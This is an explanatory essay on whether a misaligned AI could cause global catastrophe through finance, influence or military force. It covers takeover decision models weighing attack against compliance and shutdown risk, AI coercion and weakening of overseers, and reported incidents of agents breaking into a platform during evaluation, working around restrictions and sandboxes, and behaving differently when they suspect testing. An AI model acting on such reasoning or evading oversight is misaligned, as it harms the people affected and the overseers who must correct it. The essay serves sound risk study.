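# Could a hostile AI cause a global catastrophe through finance, influence or military force?

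## What counts as a catastrophic action by an AI

An artificial intelligence system is software, so it can affect the world beyond its computers only through channels such as payments, messages, commands to machines and people who act on its advice. Its possible effects on a whole society therefore depend a good deal on what that society has connected to it.

Those connections fall roughly into three channels. The economic channel consists of markets, banks and supply chains. Its gravest failure is a systemic crisis, in which trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer make payments or provide credit. The informational channel consists of what people and their leaders believe. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change those beliefs. The military channel consists of weapons and the people who command them. Its central danger is escalation, in which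 a conflict grows more violent, up to the use of nuclear weapons.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list finance, influence and military force among the ways AI could contribute to a civilisation-scale disaster, along with cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and biological or chemical weapons. They also point out that these routes interact. For instance, a public that no longer trusts official announcements is harder to guide through an economic shock or a military crisis.

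### Hostile systems, and harm without hostility

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A hostile AI is a misaligned system that acts against people to further those aims. Neither term implies hatred or consciousness. A system can act against people its aims don't concern because having more money, or fewer people able to interrupt it, may help it finish what it is doing.

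Many AI-related harms involve no hostile system. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind plan for systems that match highly skilled humans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort severe harms by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who directs the system to do damage. In misalignment, it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Accidents, which they call "mistakes", have no adversary, because the system does not know what its output will lead to. Their fourth category, structural risks (more plainly, emergent harm), covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also treat misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as causes, but they treat accidents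 as something that makes every other risk worse.

This classification matters because the remedies differ and can even conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that follows its user's intentions more faithfully is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it is also more useful to a user who wants to do harm. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle.

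None of these boundaries is sharp. The DeepMind scheme depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They apply it to a bias that training has made instinctive and to a system that has come to "believe" a harmful action is good. A misaligned system that enlists a malicious human falls under two headings.

### The market crash as a test case

Suppose trading agents, AI systems that buy and sell on their owners' behalf, cause share prices to collapse while each is working as its owner intended. Which kind of harm is this?

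The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American stock prices plunged briefly, is a precedent from before modern AI. That September, staff of the two federal market regulators traced the trigger to one investor who wanted to hedge a position by selling 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the stock market (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that matched its selling to recent trading volume and ignored price and time. CNNMoney (2010) adds that worries about European debt had already put the market under stress that day. The program did what it was set to do, and nobody involved wanted a crash.

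What AI agents add to this picture is similarity. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trades into two parts: a corrective part, which pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and a residual, which is everything else. If the residuals of different agents are independent, they cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, they do not. For $N$ agents whose residuals have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average residual is

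$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more agents join the market, while the second stays the same. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and estimated the second term at 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). Pairs of more capable models agreed more closely, but whether both models came from the same developer made no significant difference. The trend with capability rests on rather little data, because seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs.

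Agreement among traders is not harmful in itself. In a simulated market for one asset, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same commentary, claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The test was harsh because the commentary was unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower figure, and because each simulated market used a single model.

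*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that AI trading agents can crash a simulated market without false news, an attacker or a compromised agent. An ordinary sell-off that would have lowered prices by 2.6% became a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 agents built on a DeepSeek model. Agents built on a Gemini model did some buying as prices fell, but 800 of them still produced a crash in 92% of runs. Agents built on a third model, Luna, did not trade on price changes alone, and the sell-off was no worse with them than without any agents.

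The DeepSeek crash is emergent harm. The crash involving misled agents could be classified in more than one way. If a manipulator planted the commentary, it was a human attack carried out through other people's software, which is similar to misuse. If honest analysts wrote it and were wrong, the agents would make the same trades, but the harm would be emergent. The crash would be the work of a hostile AI only if some system had driven the price down to further an aim that nobody gave it. The price chart could look the same in all these cases, so a crash, even one with AI agents at the centre, is not by itself evidence of a hostile system. An investigator would need to know why the agents traded as they did, and whether correcting one system would have prevented the fall.

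That last test is part of the definition of structural risk, but it is hard to apply when 300 agents run on the same model. Correcting one agent would presumably change very little, while correcting the model might well prevent the crash, as the Luna result suggests. The definition doesn't specify whether the 300 copies are one system or many. For practical purposes, it seems best to treat whatever a developer could fix all at once as one system.

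### Four outcomes that need separate evidence

A reasonable threshold for a catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or trillions of dollars, from which society may still recover. Other writers set different thresholds. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Apollo Research, starts its middle category, "bounded" loss of control, at losses of about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from American national risk assessment. That is roughly a thousandth of a trillion dollars, so estimates from different works are often estimates of different things.

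Beyond the recoverable catastrophe lie three permanent endpoints, which Sienicki and Sienicki keep strictly apart. Each of the three is an existential catastrophe.

| Outcome | What people lose | What may remain | What an argument for it has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Lives or wealth on an enormous scale | Society and its ability to rebuild | Why the harm outruns efforts to contain it |
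| Irreversible collapse | The capacity to keep or restore a viable civilisation | Human beings, possibly a great many | Why the survivors could never reorganise |
| Permanent disempowerment | Real influence over the future, and any realistic way to regain it | A large and even prosperous population | Why no institution could take the decisions back |
| Extinction | Every human life | No people at all | Why nobody survives anywhere |

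Evidence that an AI could cause one kind of catastrophe does not show that it could cause another. People live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every major bank and government would still need some further mechanism to reach everyone else. If a society still lay in ruins after fifty years, that would show that recovery is slow, but not that it is impossible. People might also be disempowered without a disaster, by handing over one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until they had no practical way to take them back.

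The logic fits in one line. Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe caused through AI, and $Q$ the probability that humanity, given that catastrophe, avoids all three permanent endpoints. Then

$$P(\text{existential outcome}) = p\,(1-Q) + P(\text{existential outcome without a catastrophe})$$

As an invented example, if $p$ is 10% and $Q$ is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. If someone then showed that markets are more fragile than anyone had thought, and $p$ doubled as a result, that term would double too, but we would have learned nothing about $Q$. Two people can therefore agree on the danger of a crash or a war and still differ a hundredfold on the probability of extinction. $Q$ also can't be calculated by multiplying the chances of escaping each of the three endpoints, because the endpoints are not independent.

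The phrase "loss of control" causes much confusion because it covers both recoverable and permanent situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses it to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework for emergency response on the difference between those two cases. Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily cause extinction, since in some cases humanity would survive but be permanently marginalized.

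The literature describes these outcomes in less detail than its volume suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and one each involved economic disruption, the manipulation of people and large-scale war. The share for extinction probably overstates how concrete the writing on it is because, as they note, the economic damage from extinction is unusually easy to estimate.

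*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible AI disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Flash crashes are in the first group. A catastrophe caused by a hostile AI is in the second, so evidence about it has to come from models, experiments and smaller events. The third group is a reason not to treat any list of possible disasters as complete.

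### From "superpowers" to conditions

The best-known early catalogue is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research (which includes the creation of military force) and economic productivity. The list covers the economic, informational and military channels in rudimentary form. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

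The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence would give a machine greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but does not dominate mice the way humans dominate other animals.

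Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) partly avoids this objection by not assuming superior intelligence. Karnofsky used published estimates of computing costs to argue that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky answered the complaint that software has no body by arguing that people would rightly worry about a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet alone. Davis's elephant example does not apply to this argument, which depends on numbers and resources. But Karnofsky assumed that the copies would coordinate against humanity and put off explaining why.

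By 2023, lists of AI dangers had grown to include more than hostile AI. The overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which Sienicki and Sienicki draw on, covers malicious users, careless organisations and competitive pressure to deploy too early alongside misaligned systems.

Davis's objection still raises a useful question about how an AI's abilities turn into effects. Sienicki and Sienicki answer with a set of conditions. The first is relevant capability, since a system can excel at mathematics and have no influence beyond the people using it. The second is access, meaning the accounts, tools, permissions and physical systems through which an AI can act. The same model poses a different risk in a sealed test environment than in a bank's payment system. Stix and colleagues divide access into what the system's surroundings make possible, such as a link to a trading platform, and what the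 system has authority to do with it. Restricting access helps but may not be enough, because a system that can read a database without changing it can still mislead the person who relies on its summary.

The third condition is persistence, which lets effects build up and lets a system adjust after a setback. It is the least strict condition because a single brief action can have lasting consequences.

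Last, the barriers have to be weak. A barrier is anything that prevents, detects, interrupts or limits a harmful action, or that allows recovery from it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes two of the barriers that financial markets already have: position limits, which cap how much any one trader can hold, and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices swing too sharply. A single fault or event can defeat several barriers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

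These conditions all concern opportunity, and they apply to a careless system or a malicious user almost as well as to a hostile AI. A hostile act also requires the AI to have a propensity to use its abilities harmfully, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists separately from capability and deployment setting.

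## Why a misaligned system might attempt large-scale harm

Ability and access give a system the opportunity to do damage, but not a reason to do it. The argument that a misaligned AI would have a reason rests on four premises:

1. The system makes plans in pursuit of long-term aims.
2. Those aims conflict with what people want.
3. Resources, and freedom from human interference, would help it achieve them.
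4. Given its options, harmful action looks better to it than compliance.

Here "looks better" means only that the system ranks the option higher. Much of the published debate is about how useful power is, but it is harder to establish how seeking power compares with complying.

### Does the system plan for the long term?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of a 2025 series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, breaks this premise into parts. The system has to be able to search for plans and choose between them, its behaviour has to come from that process, and it has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Its search has to include plans for seizing power without permission, which Carlsmith calls "going rogue". It also has to care at least a little about how the world turns out, over a period long enough to acquire power and use it. A system with ten minutes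 to finish a coding task, for example, might benefit from extra computers but have no time to obtain them.

Carlsmith expects such systems mainly because developers are trying to build them. An AI that could run a company or carry out a new experiment would meet most of these conditions. The long time horizon is the least certain condition because many useful tasks are short, though some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are not. Developers could also create a long horizon by accident, for example if a system interprets an instruction to avoid harm as covering harm in the distant future.

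Some researchers doubt that advanced AI will have coherent goals. They think its behaviour might come from many competing habits instilled by training, each triggered by particular situations, like people's quick intuitive reactions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who discuss this view at length, reply that a neural network can learn to plan internally even if its training only reinforces successful actions, and that planning is too useful for a very capable system to lack. They add that training selects habits for their usefulness, so the habits could include grabbing resources. This last argument seems weaker, because habits that work in familiar situations needn't add up to a sustained campaign against people.

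The scope of a system's goals matters as much as whether it plans. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2025) contrasts two stock-trading systems. One aims to advise on a single trade within the next minute, while the other aims to make money, with no limit on how much, when or by what means. Only the second has much use for control over society, and Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

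### How badly would its aims conflict with human ones?

Training can go wrong in at least two ways. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want, or a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an example of the second: an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. More generally, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that training rewards a system's behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

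Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and sometimes escape notice, but doubts that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not worryingly so. To accept a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighed that harm. Thorstad argues that the known examples of misdirected goals are far less severe than this, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, have a good grasp of morality. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral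 reasons.

That test shows that a model can recognise the right answer, not that it would act on it. Rendall and colleagues make the same distinction about superintelligent systems, which might understand moral truths and still not follow them. They also note that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. These are reasons to distrust reassuring evidence, but they are not evidence of a severe conflict, so they do not answer Thorstad's question about size.

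### Would power help?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who gave one of the original arguments for it, argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better results. Grey and Segerie give the example of an AI that manages a company's supply chain. It might line up backup suppliers, prefer dedicated computers and resist being shut down at a busy time, because all of these help keep deliveries running.

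How far this reasoning applies depends on the scope of the system's goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that a robot fetching coffee has a reason to survive only until it has delivered the coffee.

Several researchers have tried to formalise the idea mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most reward functions lead an optimal agent to keep its options open and therefore avoid shutdown. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that such theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about goals or surroundings, and offers a more general treatment. Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's final goals by assigning values to outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

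Suppose, for example, that an agent faces three possible outcomes, A, B and C, each equally likely to be its favourite. One choice leads to A for certain, and another leaves the agent free to pick B or C. The second choice is better with a probability of two-thirds, because it keeps two of the three outcomes available. If it kept A available as well, it could never be worse, whatever the agent valued.

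In practice, one position rarely offers every option that another does. Selling a factory for cash makes some things possible and others impossible, so whether the sale makes the owner more powerful depends on what the owner wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. The idea that power is a convergent goal therefore predicts less than its popular versions suggest. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because someone who can bring about nearly any outcome has nearly every option that anyone else has.

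Another objection, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that the comparison should be between extreme and moderate power, not between power and none. An AI might do better by working directly on its task than by gathering ever more resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a capable system could do both, just as people look after their general health even though drinking water matters more to their survival. They also argue that more power would continue to help with open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure everywhere and for ever. This is a good answer for such goals, but the argument then depends on the long horizon, which was the least certain part of the first premise.

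Even if power is useful to an AI, people would not necessarily lose anything when it gained power. Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. A scientist who cures cancer and becomes rich gains a great deal of power to do things, and so do many patients. Instrumental convergence is a claim about this kind of power. An AI would need some further reason to take power from people, for instance that their labour is useful to it or that they might switch it off.

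### When harm beats compliance

Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of punishment, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. An agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power is useful to it, and it is even less certain to pursue power to the point of catastrophe. The analogy assumes that the agent has scruples, but whether an AI has them, and how strong they are, depends on how badly its training has gone wrong.

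According to Carlsmith, earlier writers could pass over the question of whether a misaligned AI would attempt a takeover because they mostly imagined an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure, and its scruples matter less because it can look for a route that violates none of them. Even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate an attempt. If takeover is difficult, the system's choice depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much it values success, how much it dislikes the necessary means, how bad failure would be and how satisfactory its situation is without any attempt.

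Most of this fits into one inequality. Let $p$ be the chance of success as the system estimates it, and let $S$, $F$ and $C$ be the values it assigns to success, failure and compliance. It makes the attempt if

$$pS + (1-p)F > C$$

As long as success is better than failure, this is the same as

$$p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

If success is worth $S=1$ and failure $F=0$, a system that values compliance at $C=0.3$ needs a chance of success above 30% for an attempt to be worthwhile. At $C=0.6$, it needs a chance above 60%. If failure is much worse, say $F=-1$, the threshold for $C=0.3$ rises from 30% to 65%.

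Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, used this kind of comparison to criticise the early arguments. If an AI is uncertain whether it could defeat humanity, lowering its odds of success also weakens its motive to try. Suppose compliance is worth 0.3 to the system, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0, and better barriers cut its chance of success from 50% to 20%. If the system would try regardless, the risk of a successful attack falls to 20%. If it attacks only when that is worth more than complying, and judges its chances correctly, the risk falls to zero. Shulman also suggested building systems whose demands for resources people could easily meet, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gains from cooperation and from successful aggression. Both would raise the value of compliance relative to success.

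The value of compliance depends partly on what people are likely to do to a compliant system. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives a reward $r$ in each period that it operates. It discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per period, and people shut it down with probability $q$ in each period. It can instead take over at a one-time cost $K$ and run undisturbed from the next period on. The two courses are worth

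$$V_{\text{comply}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-q)}, \qquad V_{\text{takeover}} = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - K$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, compliance is worth about 50 periods of reward, and takeover is worth 99 minus whatever reward the system gives up to achieve it. A system that does not mind harming people would therefore give up as much as about 49 periods of reward to take over.

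This result is less alarming than it looks because Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown but that attempting a takeover has no other penalty. With the other numbers unchanged, the system would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. If a compliant system's chance of being shut down were 0.1% per period instead of 1%, it would need about a 92% chance. So the motive in this model comes largely from the risk of being shut down while behaving well. If people shut down only systems that misbehaved, a compliant system would have much less reason to attempt a takeover.

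The inequality treats the decision as a single choice between two options, although a real system would have many, including small unauthorised actions with small rewards. It has no separate term for scruples about the means, so these have to be included in the value of success. Since $p$ is the system's own estimate, an overconfident system might attempt something hopeless and do great damage while failing. A system driven by habits might not make this comparison at all.

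The inequality also leaves out negotiation. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model of war in which two parties compete for resources and fighting destroys some of them. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ of the original total from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is then better for both sides than war.

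Goldstein nevertheless thinks that the risk of war is substantial, because such deals can fail. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each demands at least 56% of what is at stake, and no split can satisfy both. Such disagreement is more likely with an AI than between two armies with long records, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A deal may also fail because nobody can trust it to last. People would have little reason to expect an AI to keep its promises once it had become much stronger, and some deals, such as an agreement about an off-switch, would themselves change who is stronger. Goldstein's argument applies to AIs whose power is broadly comparable to humanity's, since a vastly stronger system would have no need to bargain.

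### Three uses of a channel

Finance, influence and military force could serve a misaligned system in three ways, which would look different and do different kinds of damage.

A misaligned system might cause large-scale harm in order to gain resources. Bales lists money, land, natural resources, factories and equipment among the things an AI might acquire. This would hurt people if the system stole, or bought up something scarce that they need, but acquisition can also be harmless, as when a better mining technique leaves everybody with more metal. Rendall and colleagues consider harm as a by-product of pursuing other goals the most important concern about superintelligent AI. They borrow Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who bears ants no malice but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

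A channel can also weaken opponents who might switch the system off or build a rival to it. How much harm this involves depends on the system's aims. Bales suggests that a system with modest aims might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. A system trying to achieve a vast goal as fully as possible might treat even slight interference as a threat and become repressive. Force also risks retaliation, possibly with the help of other AIs that people still control. Trade might protect the system better, because people who profit from trading with it have a reason to leave it running.

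A misaligned system could also threaten harm to coerce people. Rendall and colleagues mention that an AI might seek bargaining leverage through critical systems or sensitive information. A threat works best if it never has to be carried out, so being able to cause a disaster might be more useful to the system than causing one. But the system would have to reveal itself as an adversary. People would also have to believe that it would do the damage if they refused and refrain if they gave in. Believing that it would refrain requires the kind of trust that Goldstein expects to be missing.

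These uses can conflict. A financial collapse might leave governments too distracted to interfere, but it would also wipe out any wealth the system had accumulated.

### Would an AI that wrecked the economy harm itself?

Computers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people currently supply all of them. An AI that destroyed the economy would therefore seem to destroy its own means of survival.

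The inequality shows how strong this objection can be. Economic ruin reduces $S$, the value of success. If $S$ falls below $C$, no chance of success is high enough. For example, if compliance is worth 0.6 and victory over a ruined world 0.5, the system would prefer to comply even if it were certain to win. This constraint applies even if, as Goldstein suggests, AI systems may attach little value to territory or physical resources, because their data centres still need land and electricity.

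The objection is a good reason to doubt that a system would deliberately destroy everything it relies on, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would gain resources or make threats, since both are compatible with a functioning economy. A dependent system would have a reason to keep power stations and factories running while it took control of them, which would lead towards human disempowerment rather than extinction.

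Dependence may also be temporary. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability in which an AI is strong enough to gain power over people but still has something to gain from controlling them. A weaker system can't take power, while a stronger one can do its own work and has little to fear from people, so it has less reason to control them. Bales leaves open whether this zone exists. If abilities improve gradually, systems may pass through it, and a system with uneven abilities might be able to seize power long before it could manage without human workers. A system above the zone would not be safe either. Bales adds that it might change the world drastically for reasons of its own, and it would have one less incentive not to harm people because it would no longer need them.

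Dependence gives no protection against mistakes either. People depend on their banks, and that has not prevented banking crises.

### What present systems have done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions from its overseers, gaining access to real-world systems and preventing people from switching it off. The assessment appeared early in the year, before the strongest current models and two disclosures that bear on it.

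In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored (August 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

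Neither case is yet evidence of a hostile long-term aim. An agent that breaks a rule to get a better score or finish an assignment may have no aim that lasts beyond the task. It could have been given a badly chosen reward, or misunderstood what it was allowed to do. The evidence would be stronger if a system pursued the same unapproved aim across unrelated tasks, did worse at its assignments for the sake of that aim, or kept hiding what it had done when concealment no longer helped with the task.

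The incidents are still relevant to other parts of the argument. They involved capable agents doing complicated work, so examples of misdirected behaviour no longer come only from toy environments. They also show that agents can break restrictions when doing so helps with a task, although the harm in these cases was far smaller than the harm Thorstad doubts an AI would accept. With enough access, an agent could do serious damage while pursuing only its current task.

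Anthropic's latest assessment is more reassuring. In November 2026 it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

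A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave well everywhere, or it may do so only when it expects someone to be watching. Penalising the bad behaviour that developers catch does not show which is true. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if seeking power helps a system earn rewards, such penalties may teach it to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is monitoring it closely.

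## Disruption of the financial system

Software can easily act through the financial system because almost everything in it, including selling shares and moving deposits, is done through messages and database entries. But most shocks to the system stay small. When a bank takes a loss, a trading program misfires or a payment service goes down for an afternoon, whoever holds the losses can usually absorb them. An AI could cause a catastrophe this way only if the shock spread, which economists were studying long before AI became a concern.

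### What turns a shock into a crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, attribute financial crises going back to 1763 to the same three weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and opacity. Because the triggers and details vary greatly between crises, they doubt that people or machines will learn to predict crises from past data.

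Borrowing, or leverage, multiplies losses and can force investors to sell. For example, a fund might hold $100 million of bonds, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund loses half its own money, leaving it with $5 million against $95 million of bonds. If its lenders insist on the original ten-to-one ratio of bonds to the fund's own money, it has to sell $45 million of bonds, nearly half of what it holds. Those sales lower the price further, which may force other funds to sell too.

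A mild version of this happened in 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026), hedge funds have borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets, and their selling as they cut their debts helped raise French borrowing costs. Little of the trouble reached other markets. The Bank thinks that in a severe stress, such selling could stop markets from working properly and pass losses to the banks that lent the money.

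A bank normally tries to make a profit without taking too much risk. When failure looks possible, it tries to survive, so it hoards cash and moves into the safest assets it can find. That is sensible for the bank, but it deprives others of a lender or a buyer. In a run, the same thing happens on a larger scale, with many investors or depositors withdrawing their money at once because each expects the others to.

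Opacity makes both problems worse. If everyone knew which bank was insolvent, they would avoid that bank and keep dealing with the rest. When they can't tell, it is safer to avoid all of them.

### A model of the decision to run

Danielsson and Uthemann use a simple model to ask what AI adds to this. A large number of investors, some human and some AI, face a shock. Each of them either runs, by selling or withdrawing, or stays. The symbols are:

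- $\theta$, the system's resilience, meaning the share of investors whose departure would bring it down. If $\theta$ is 0.3, a crisis begins once 30% have left.
- $a$, the share of investors who run. There is a crisis if $a$ reaches $\theta$.
- $c$, the cost of staying, such as interest on the money that an investor borrowed to buy the asset.
- $b$, what an investor who stays receives if there is no crisis. It is larger than $c$.
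- $\mu$, the share of investors that are AIs.
- $p$, the chance that a human who tries to get out succeeds. An AI always succeeds.

Running pays nothing and costs nothing, whatever the others do. Staying pays off only if there is no crisis.

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | $0$ | $0$ |
| Stay | $-c$ | $b-c$ |

Nobody in the model wants a crisis, because everyone would gain $b-c$ if they all stayed and the system held. But no investor can see what the others will do. Each has a slightly inaccurate reading of $\theta$ and runs if that reading falls below some cut-off.

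In a market where everyone who runs gets out, an investor whose reading is exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether most of the others have better or worse readings. To this investor, the share who will run is equally likely to be any value from none to all, so the chance that it is smaller than the market's resilience, $\theta$, is $\theta$. Staying brings in $b$ with that probability and costs $c$ in any case, so the expected gain is $\theta b - c$. This is zero at the threshold $\theta^* = c/b$, and there is a crisis if resilience is below it.

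If $c/b$ is 0.4, a system with a resilience of 0.3 fails, though it could have survived losing a quarter of its investors. All of them would have done better by staying.

Now let the two groups differ in speed. A human who tries to leave succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise is left in the same position as someone who stayed. If every investor tried to leave, the share who actually got out would be $(1-\mu)p + \mu$. The threshold shrinks in proportion:

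$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\,\big[(1-\mu)p + \mu\big]$$

With $c/b$ at 0.4, the thresholds are:

| Chance that a human gets out ($p$) | No AI investors | Half AI | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

A higher threshold is worse because the system needs more resilience to avoid a run. In the upper row, a system with a resilience of 0.25 is safe when all its investors are human and fails when half of them are AIs. The AIs in this calculation have the same goals as the humans and no better information. The human market was safer only because half of the investors who panicked would not get out in time, which made panicking less worthwhile for everyone.

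The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the lower row, where people can already get out nine times in ten, replacing all of them with AIs raises the threshold only from 0.36 to 0.40. The model therefore predicts the largest effect in markets where people are slow, and little effect in markets that are already fast.

The formula leaves out two other effects. First, AI investors may read the state of the system more accurately than people do. In the model, this does not move the threshold, but it makes runs all-or-nothing because hardly any investors misread the situation and go against the rest. Second, AI investors may rely more on shared information, because they learn from similar data and often have similar designs. If shared information is precise enough compared with what each investor knows privately, there is no longer a single threshold, and whether a system in a given condition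 suffers a run might depend on what investors expect. The second effect seems more worrying because Ross and colleagues found closer agreement between more capable AI models, but the model of runs gives no number for it.

### What the model cannot show

Each investor in the model decides only once, so the model cannot show how quickly a crisis would unfold. Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that a crisis might take minutes or hours where it once took days or weeks, but they base this on a separate argument about the speed of machine trading and the advantage of selling first. The model treats resilience as a fixed input, so AI can neither raise it through better risk management nor lower it by helping firms borrow more. The model also leaves out central banks and deposit insurance. Nobody has measured $b$, $c$ or $p$ in a real market for this purpose.

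The probability of a crisis depends on how resilience is distributed as well as on $\theta^*$. Raising $\theta^*$ from 0.20 to 0.40 would double that probability if resilience were equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, but would not change it if resilience never fell below 0.5.

The model doesn't include hostility either, so a hostile AI would have to enter it as the source of the shock. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that even a small, coordinated burst of misinformation could push investors' beliefs past the point at which they start a run. That follows from the model, but only for a financial system weak enough for a run to bring it down.

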